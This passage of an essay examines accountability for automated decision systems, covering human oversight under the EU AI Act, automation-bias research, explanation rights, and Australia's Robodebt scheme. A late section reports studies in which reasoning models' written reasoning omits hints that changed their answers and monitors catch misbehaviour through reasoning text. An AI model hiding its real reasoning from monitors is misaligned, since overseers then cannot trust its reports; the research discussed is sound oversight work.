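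Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. If the city deliberately programmed unlawful cuts, the system could satisfy both conditions, and it would be clear whom to blame. The conditions also do not provide a forum, so the reviewer may understand that people can blame her even though nobody has the standing to question her or her superiors. The theory requires the system to respond to reasons "sufficiently" but does not specify how often that is, so whoever applies the theory must choose the threshold.

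### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

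Article 14 therefore covers the reviewer's four steps fairly well, and also the half of tracing that concerns understanding. It does not require anyone to understand that they will have to answer for the system, and it leaves most of tracking to the Act's rules on accuracy and risk management. It also sets no maximum caseload and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The city could give the reviewer a good manual, a clear screen and a stop button, and then send her more cases than anyone could read. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act offers no evidence for its assumption that oversight is effective.

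These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

### How well people catch a system's errors

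Doubts about this kind of job long predate the Act. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest remaining task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. An officer who has calculated hundreds of claims by hand will probably recognise back pay, but a successor who has only checked the system's calculations may not.

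Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared research on human oversight with 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input, which none of the seven defined precisely. Green found that most studies contradicted the policies' assumption that people can tell when to overrule an algorithm. Police in London, for example, judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overruled algorithms that advised them on pretrial release, they often did so to detain people the algorithm would have released. However, Green noted an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's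 errors.

Even specialists can show strong automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product.

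Some errors are harder to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people on an online work platform ten tables from company reports and asked whether a greenhouse-gas emissions figure, supposedly found by AI, was correct. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to recognise. Most participants could compare two numbers, but many did not know enough to judge whether a figure was the right kind of number, and the error in the cleaner's back pay also takes knowledge of the rules to catch.

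Beck and colleagues also tested a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, which had no meaningful effect. When participants had to supply the right figure for every error they reported, they reported fewer errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Participants sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and a reviewer who meets one error in a hundred has less reason to stay suspicious.

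Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people oversee AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants in earlier interviews had described the same pattern. One had been accepting an AI system's work without much thought until it cited a nonexistent article, which, the participant said, "snapped me out of it".

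A better display may increase people's confidence without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

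Oversight has worked better when people knew the task well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise and a familiar task were not enough for the radiologists, probably because a mammogram offers no quick way to prove a suggestion wrong. Both the medical-education review and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, link automation bias to how hard it is to verify an answer. A failed software test or a swapped digit is evidence that does not depend on the system's own account. The reviewer in the housing office would have such evidence if her screen showed the cleaner's last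 six payslips.

People also miss many errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which researchers inserted major errors into scientific papers and sent them to reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. So AI is not to blame for all of the poor detection. But a person overseeing an AI system can have far more to check, because the system can make thousands of decisions a day, while a scientist writes a few papers a year.

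### One reviewer and 10,000 decisions

Suppose the housing system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which is 100 errors. The reviewer has two minutes for each case, so she can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If she picks them at random, they will contain 2.4 errors on average. If she detects 60 per cent of the errors in those cases, a generous figure given the experiments, she catches about 1.4 of the day's 100 errors.

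| Arrangement | Cases checked a day | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random cases | 240 | 1.4 |
| One reviewer who never misses an error, random cases | 240 | 2.4 |
| Ten reviewers, random cases | 2,400 | 14.4 |
| Forty-two reviewers, every case | 10,000 | 60 |
| One reviewer, flagged cases first | 240 | about 25 |

Even if training made the reviewer perfect, she would catch only one more error a day, because she never sees the other 97 or 98. Adding reviewers helps in proportion to their number, but the city would need 42 to check everything, which might defeat the purpose of buying the system, and they would still miss 40 errors a day.

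Selecting cases by risk helps far more. The last row assumes that a second program can recognise half of the errors. The program flags 80 per cent of those, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct, so the reviewer receives 50 flagged cases with 40 real errors and catches 24. She spends her other 190 checks on random cases and catches slightly less than one more error. Both 80 per cent figures come from *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the American food-aid programme. In that simulation, results still depended on how well reviewers handled flagged cases. When they corrected every real error flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target using flags alone. When they corrected only 60 per cent, 17 did. Combining flags with ordinary review raised these numbers to 27 and 24.

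When cases are selected by risk, errors the second program cannot recognise go almost unchecked. If one of these is a mistake in handling back pay, it will affect nearly every claimant who receives back pay. Only the reviewer's random checks could reveal it, and an office trying to save money would probably cut those checks first.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* defines the accountability lag as the widening gap between how fast AI expands consequential action and how fast institutions can govern it. The essay measures the lag by accountability elasticity, which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows with the system's output. To estimate this, an institution can ask which of its safeguards would grow if use of the system increased a hundredfold. The essay's example of failure is the American health insurer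 Cigna, whose doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At a hundred times its present size, the housing system would make a million decisions and 10,000 errors a day. A single reviewer would still catch about 1.4 errors a day, or one in 7,000. The city would need 100 reviewers to catch the same share of errors as it does now, and about 4,200 to check every case. The program that flags risky cases would handle the larger volume, but it would produce 5,000 flags a day, enough work for 21 people. The logs would grow automatically, but nobody would have more time to read them.

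Two safeguards work as well for a million decisions as for 10,000: a switch that stops the payment run, and a random sample of 240 cases to detect a general decline. If the error rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, the reviewer would find about seven errors a day instead of one or two. She corrects very few individual decisions, but she can give useful warning of problems in the system as a whole, provided that someone acts on what she finds.

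The alarm is poor at detecting rare errors. A fault affecting one decision in 10,000 would appear in her sample about once every 42 days. By then it would have harmed more than 4,000 people in the larger system, and she might not recognise it when she saw it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Suppose the newspapers discover the back-pay error and the city names the reviewer as the official responsible for checking the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

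Green describes how this happened in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

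He is right about the chief and the companies, but the detective had some control. An officer who knows that most matches are wrong can look for other evidence before arresting anyone, and this detective apparently had the authority to do so. The housing reviewer is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. Most of the errors the city might blame her for never appeared on her screen, and she didn't choose the system or the size of her sample.

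A defender of named overseers can reply that people take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves. This fits the theory of Grote and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with accountability, the task and the interface. Without a named person, everyone can assume that someone else is checking. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, says that an AI workflow shouldn't be running "if nobody's name is on it".

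However, she wants the named owner to have the power to change or suspend the workflow, a power the reviewer lacks. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware makes a similar distinction in the same article: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." Both are practitioners giving opinions, but the distinction is fair. The reviewer should answer for the care she takes over her 240 cases, and the manager who decided that 240 were enough should answer for the other 9,760.

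### Giving the overseer a job that can be done

A reviewer needs the authority to stop a system across many cases as well as correct individual ones. If she finds the same error in the payments of five claimants with back pay, correcting those five leaves the error in place for claimants outside her sample. She needs the right to halt the payment run for all similar cases. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends written rules for stopping an AI agent when something looks even slightly wrong, and enough organisational support to make stopping normal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling a system must not harm the career of a reviewer whose employer measures how many cases she completes. If an agent continues despite objections, it must also be possible to stop it from outside, for instance by cancelling its access to payments.

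Limits on workload are less straightforward, because a lighter load increases the number of errors caught only if the city also hires more people or selects the reviewer's cases better. If the city only halved her caseload to 120, she would see half as many errors and catch at most 1.2 a day, down from 1.4. Research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people short of time relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. But two minutes is too short for some decisions, and a claimant whose case the reviewer does open is entitled to have it read properly.

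Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the system's, which makes it harder for her to agree by habit. Green considers this promising. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made their own identification before they received advice. The researchers classified no more than 9 per cent of cases in either group as automation bias, but they did not design the comparison to test whether judging first had helped. The method also takes more time, because the reviewer has to work out every case herself.

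Planted errors would show whether she is really checking. Hvizdalova suspects rubber-stamping when people approve 99 per cent of what an AI system proposes. But if the system is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches every error would approve 99 per cent of its proposals, and one who misses nearly every error might too. If the city added ten known errors a day to her queue, it would have 200 results after twenty working days, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about seven percentage points. It would have to withdraw the false decisions before they reached anyone's bank account. It would also have to include errors that are hard to catch. Beck and colleagues' participants would have scored 82 per cent on swapped digits and 31 per cent on errors of understanding, so an office that planted only the easy kind would overestimate how well its reviewer detects errors.

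Green proposes that oversight start with the institution, before anyone reviews individual decisions. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human checks work. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. If officials trusted an algorithm only if people constantly overruled it, they would have to improve it or give it up. Under this procedure, the city would have had to test its reviewers on realistic cases and publish the result, and the councillors would have learned that the reviewers caught 1.4 errors in 100.

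The procedure would put the burden of explanation on the people who choose the system, which makes it a better answer to the moral crumple zone than more training for reviewers. But it would be slow, and the city would need to repeat the tests each time the supplier made a significant change to the system.

To get her benefit back, the cleaner still needs an official who can hear her case and change the decision. Green warns that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may not know that they can complain. When one appeal succeeds, the city could lighten that burden by looking for every other claimant with back pay, but only if it has kept a record of how the system reached each decision.

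## Records and explanations of what a system did

A log of every housing decision would let the city find the other claimants with back pay, but it would not show why the system wrongly counted a lump sum as a wage, or why the city chose to use the system. A forum may want any of four things: a record of what happened, a causal account of why the model produced its output, a justification of the decision to use the system, and a reason that the affected person can contest. People often call all four "explanation" and then assume that anyone who has supplied one has supplied the rest.

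### Four answers to one refused loan

Suppose a baker asks her bank for €15,000 to buy an oven. The bank's model estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent.

The record contains the time, the model version, the input data, the estimate and the name of any employee who looked at the case. An ombudsman could use it to establish that no clerk had singled the baker out. But even a complete record might not show why the estimate was 14 per cent.

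To give a causal account, an engineer would have to trace the estimate to whatever produced it. She might find that the model treats the bakery's two quiet months each summer as a sign of financial trouble. Even if the bank had deleted its log, she could find this by running the model again on the baker's copy of the application, but she could not prove that the bank had used the same version of the model for the original estimate.

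The bank's directors might justify using the model by citing a year's trial in which it approved more applicants than the loan officers did and fewer of them defaulted. They could do this without knowing how the model works or that the baker exists. Engineers can also fully understand the output of a model that nobody should be using. Kroll describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because more of them had survived in the training data. They had survived because the hospital's rules sent them straight to intensive care, so the low scores were not a safe basis for deciding who needed treatment.

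Finally, the bank might tell the baker that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €4,000 higher. She can contest the decision by replying that the bank counted only ten months of her income. The bank could find such a reason by changing one figure and rerunning the model, without knowing how the model works inside. She cannot learn from the reason whether the directors were right to adopt the model.

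A court can seek the justification for a system's decisions without examining the model. The American health insurer UnitedHealth used a system called nH Predict in decisions about nursing and rehabilitation, and patients lost coverage for care that their doctors considered necessary. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its internal AI review board works. These documents can show what managers wanted from the system and what they did when denials rose, which analyzing the software could not.

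### Who is to blame and who must pay

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states the common view that understanding why an AI system took an action is crucial to determining liability. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines that view by separating two questions that arise when an AI system causes harm: who is to blame, and who must compensate the victim. It argues that these questions require different information and that the answer to one does not entail the answer to the other.

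Suppose the company that supplied the model in the baker's case had mislabelled quiet months as missed payments in the training data, and that without the oven she loses a catering contract worth €3,600. To decide who is to blame, investigators need to know what people knew and what they could have done. They need to find out whether the supplier checked its labels, whether the bank tested the model on seasonal businesses, and whether anyone ignored a warning. The answers are in emails, test reports and minutes, and a diagram of the model's inner workings would add little.

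Compensation depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the baker would have to show only that the system caused her loss and who was legally answerable for it. The bank might pay her and recover the money from the supplier under their contract. An engineer who ignored a warning could be to blame but pay nothing, because the employer pays. Blame and compensation overlap under negligence law, which requires payment only if someone was at fault.

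The opacity of a model is a more serious obstacle when there are several possible causes. *Towards Responsible AI* mentions design flaws, biased training data, unforeseen interactions and misuse by the user. Suppose the bank had also entered the baker's income wrongly. An expert could correct one error at a time. If correcting the income lowers the estimate from 14 to 12 per cent, and retraining the model on corrected labels lowers it to 9, the supplier's error made the difference, because only the second correction brings her below the bank's limit. The expert needs access to the model and its training data, but does not need to understand how the model works internally. If the corrections gave 12 and 11 per cent separately, and 9 only when combined, neither correction alone would bring her below the limit. The court would then need some other rule for dividing the loss.

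Opacity can also give people an excuse, as Matthias feared, if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) partly answer this in *Accountable Algorithms*, where they point out that fielding a system nobody can interpret, instead of one people can interpret and govern, is itself a design decision. Even if the directors cannot explain the baker's score, they can explain why they accepted a model that nobody can interpret.

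*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole process of building a model. It holds that people make intentional decisions at every layer of a machine-learning system, so courts can trace those decisions, assess each actor's responsibility and apportion liability under existing law. Tracing decisions is a good way to identify the people to question. But applying the law is less straightforward than the paper claims, because a list of decisions does not establish how much each one contributed to the harm. The supplier's staff labelled the data intentionally without intending the model to penalise bakers.

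### Proving that an institution followed its own rule

Kroll and colleagues wanted accountability that would work even when systems are secret and complex. They thought publishing a program's source code was a poor way to achieve this. Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only how the system learns, because the decision rule comes from the data. Publication can also expose private information or help tax cheats avoid an audit. And a person who has read the published rule may still not know whether anyone applied it to her.

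They proposed that institutions design their systems to prove "procedural regularity", which has four parts:

- The institution applied the same policy in every case.
- It fixed and reliably recorded the policy before it knew whom the policy would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs to a decision can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choice.

The last part matters because an operator can secretly use a computer to rerun a lottery millions of times until a friend wins, and the code would still look fair. Kroll and colleagues used the American diversity visa lottery as their main case for this reason.

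The bank could provide such proof with two tools from cryptography. Before it considers any applications, it publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the model. The commitment does not reveal the model, but it prevents the bank from replacing it later. After refusing the baker, the bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets an outsider confirm, without seeing the model or the baker's data, that the committed model produces the bank's answer from that data. In a dispute, a court can order the bank to reveal the committed model.

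The proof would show the baker that the bank had not invented a special rule for her. It would not show that the rule was good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can consistently apply a model that mistreats every seasonal business. The proof also would not show that an employee had typed in her income correctly. If the model learned after each decision, the bank would need a new commitment for every update.

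In his later work, Kroll set conditions for ordinary records too. They must describe what the system really did and remain intact until someone reviews them, and both the reviewer and anyone who relies on the reviewer must be able to verify this. He does not require a record of every cause. Nobody demands an account of the neurons in an official's brain before judging the official's decision, and such an account would be too complex to mean anything. Bureaucracies instead give selected reasons, in a form useful to the people who need them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly holds that accountability requires understanding suited to the responsibility, along with evidence, the authority to decide and a chance to respond. By this standard, the bank's directors need to understand the results of the trial, and the engineer needs to understand the labels.

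### Why seeing is not enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a more general objection in *Seeing without knowing*. They criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system can therefore know how it works and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, some to do with knowledge and others with power. Engineers with full access to an image-recognition system, for instance, have been unable to find the source of its errors. Disclosure has little effect on a company that does not fear embarrassment, and a company can bury an important document among thousands of trivial ones. Transparency also burdens individuals, who must find the information, interpret it and persuade somebody to act.

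Ananny and Crawford would therefore look across a system as well as inside it. In the baker's case, this means examining the supplier, the bank's targets for its managers, the staff who enter the data and the regulator that receives complaints.

Their objection applies to cryptographic proofs, though it does not defeat the proposal of Kroll and colleagues, who also reject transparency as a complete solution. A proof that nobody has the power to act on is no more useful than a published model. The objection is weaker when the information goes to a court or regulator, which can demand a reply. UnitedHealth's documents, for example, became useful to its critics through an order the company had to obey.

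In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises a further concern about who interprets these systems. Engineers often explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it and reporting which inputs mattered in the imitation. Pamuk points out that the simpler model is not a replica, and experts must judge which parts of the original it should represent closely. Government officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they hire these experts from outside, sometimes from the company that built the system. The public then depends on people who are even less accountable to it than officials are.

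Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public by standards that a political process has set. They would explain why a system pursues a particular target and who gains or loses from it. Such a justification requires less technical detail than full disclosure but more argument about values. It suits a legislature or a newspaper. It would not help a person whose income a bank had entered wrongly, so it can supplement an individual explanation but not replace it.

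### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 12 along with other duties, so it will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

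Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the supplier has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 also does not require proof, of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe, that the system used the rule on file.

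The right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The leading case on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information, including a score, that indicated her credit was very good.

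An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The second court's expert thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

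The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy the law. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Viennese court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If CK's real assessment differed from the score she had received, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real assessment.

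The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when granting it would compromise a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can then examine information the person cannot see and check whether the company's explanation is true.

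*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* thus gives people a reason they can contest and a limited causal account, but it does not require the agency to justify using its model. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which the Court has interpreted broadly. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the Court's judgment.

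Pamuk would object to the Court's suggestion about different data. Such an explanation, called a counterfactual, tells people what would have changed the result, but it attributes the refusal to something about them and leaves the rule unquestioned. The institution also chooses which change to mention. The baker might have got her loan if she had earned €4,000 more, closed a credit card, or kept the same bank account for another two years. Pamuk's most worrying example is a child-protection system that told parents how to change their lives to keep their children. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

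These are good reasons not to treat counterfactuals as sufficient for public accountability. Counterfactuals are still useful for finding mistakes. The baker discovered the missing months only because the bank mentioned her income. They are less reliable as evidence of discrimination. Kroll warns that changing a person's race or gender and nothing else in the data rarely describes a realistic person, because race and gender are connected to so much else in someone's life.

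### How far people can understand current models

Credit-scoring models are often small enough for an expert to test thoroughly. Large language models contain billions of numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning alone. Interpretability researchers try to find patterns in these numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts and trace how one pattern leads to another.

Some of the most detailed results come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal patterns for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those patterns with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

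But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and working out what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words took hours. The method also replaced parts of the model with something simpler, so Pamuk's warning about imitations applies here too. Haiku was a small model even in 2025, and an AI agent may now work through millions of words in one task. Interpretability can help an investigator test a specific suspicion, but these results do not justify promising to explain any decision on request.

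*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, which they can do even with an opaque system if it has the right role. A loan officer might use a model to find missing documents, then make her own decision and be able to give reasons for it. The paper advises against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the output. That advice fits the evidence on automation bias, though an officer who privately defers to the model could still invent her reasons afterwards.

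### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The Haiku study gives a forum reason to be cautious about treating this text as the plain-language causal account it wants. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

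Anthropic's researchers tested reasoning text more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning often didn't mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

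The hints were easy to use, however, and a model may not need to write out any steps to follow one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when a task was too difficult to do without it. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), from OpenAI, likewise reported that monitors detected more misbehaviour when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Reasoning text can therefore give people good grounds to suspect misbehaviour, even if it doesn't fully explain why a model did something.

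Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, which refuses the baker's loan and writes that the baker's income is too irregular. An auditor should treat this explanation as a hypothesis to test. He can give the model the same application with a steady income, and if it still refuses the loan, something else was responsible. Without that test, the bank could give the baker and the ombudsman a fluent explanation, and neither would know whether it had anything to do with the refusal.

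Even this imperfect evidence may not last. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers from several companies and institutes warned that changes in how developers train models could make written reasoning less useful for monitoring. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Investigators of such a model will have to rely more on logs of its actions, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent. These logs can be enormous; the review of OpenAI's 2026 breaches involved 50 petabytes. Even without access to the model's interior, a forum can ask OpenAI why it considered the model safe to release when it had become harder to monitor.

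## Delegation from voters to officials to automated systems

When a government department uses an automated system, the public's elected representatives are already responsible for asking why. In parliamentary countries, they do this through a chain of delegation, which the political scientist Kaare Strøm described in 2000. Voters delegate power to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to a minister for each department, and ministers to civil servants. *Delegation and Accountability* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) compares these four stages in 17 West European democracies.

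Accountability runs in the opposite direction from delegation. If a benefits office wrongly stops people's pensions, its managers answer to the minister, the minister to the prime minister and parliament, and members of parliament to the voters. In the ideal form of the chain, each agent answers to only one principal. This makes it easy to see who answers to whom, but one failure can mislead everyone further up. For example, a minister deceived by her officials will unknowingly mislead parliament.

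Strøm describes four devices that principals use to keep agents faithful. They select agents carefully, as a party does when it vets a politician for years before making him a minister. They set contract terms that limit what agents may do and give them reasons to do it well. They require agents to report. They also rely on outside checks by courts, auditors and ombudsmen, who can review or block what an agent does.

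### From the counter to the design office

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal with the public make a large part of government policy themselves, because they decide how general rules apply to each person. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces what happened to this discretion when Dutch agencies bought computers.

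Officials who handled student grants once judged every applicant personally. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official considered the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, so the agency no longer needed staff to type it in.

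Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn laws into software. These people had to decide, for instance, how the grant system would treat travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation.

Suppose a law reduces a benefit when a claimant's income rises. The designers of the automated system must decide whether "income" means money earned in a month or money received in it. That choice cost the cleaner with back pay half her housing benefit. They also decide what the system does when an employer's figures conflict with the claimant's, how long it waits for a reply, and what it assumes if none comes. Each choice can affect more people than an official at a counter would meet in a lifetime. The minister may never hear of these choices, and no voter could name the person who made them. That person may work for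 a contractor, which answers to the department but has no direct duty to parliament.

Strøm's devices take other forms when software replaces the official. The department selects a supplier by tender, and the contract includes a technical specification. Reports come from logs and test results, and a court has to examine the software's design as well as an official's reasons. An official's ability to object to an unlawful instruction, refuse it or call a journalist has no obvious replacement, because ordinary software will carry out the instruction whenever someone runs it.

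### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt to recover money from welfare recipients who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The scheme relied on matching data and dividing one number by another, although *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) calls it an AI system.

Australian law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year, so the system spread each total evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job, claimed benefit for the other half and truthfully reported no earnings. From her annual total of A$13,000, the system would calculate earnings of A$500 in every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100, the system would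 record an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. The government would demand A$2,600 that she did not owe, and might add a 10 per cent penalty.

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had compared its data with the tax office's for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. The royal commission on Robodebt described the change in an overview included in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to supply exact pay records. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years, about fourteen times as many for each year, and wanted most of them done without its staff.

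Recipients now had to go online and disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so the department could expect averaging, which officers had previously used only in limited circumstances, to settle most cases.

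In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law magazine. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the government would have to change the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, authorised further work on the proposal. By early March, officials had drafted a version for the cabinet in which they said no legislation was needed. They left out averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The government expected the whole package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt.

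By the end of 2016 journalists and recipients were complaining loudly, and in January 2017 the department paused the online system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but an official misled the inquiry, and it concluded that the scheme was lawful. The department resumed the scheme and did not stop relying on averaging alone until after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, found against the practice in September 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that November.

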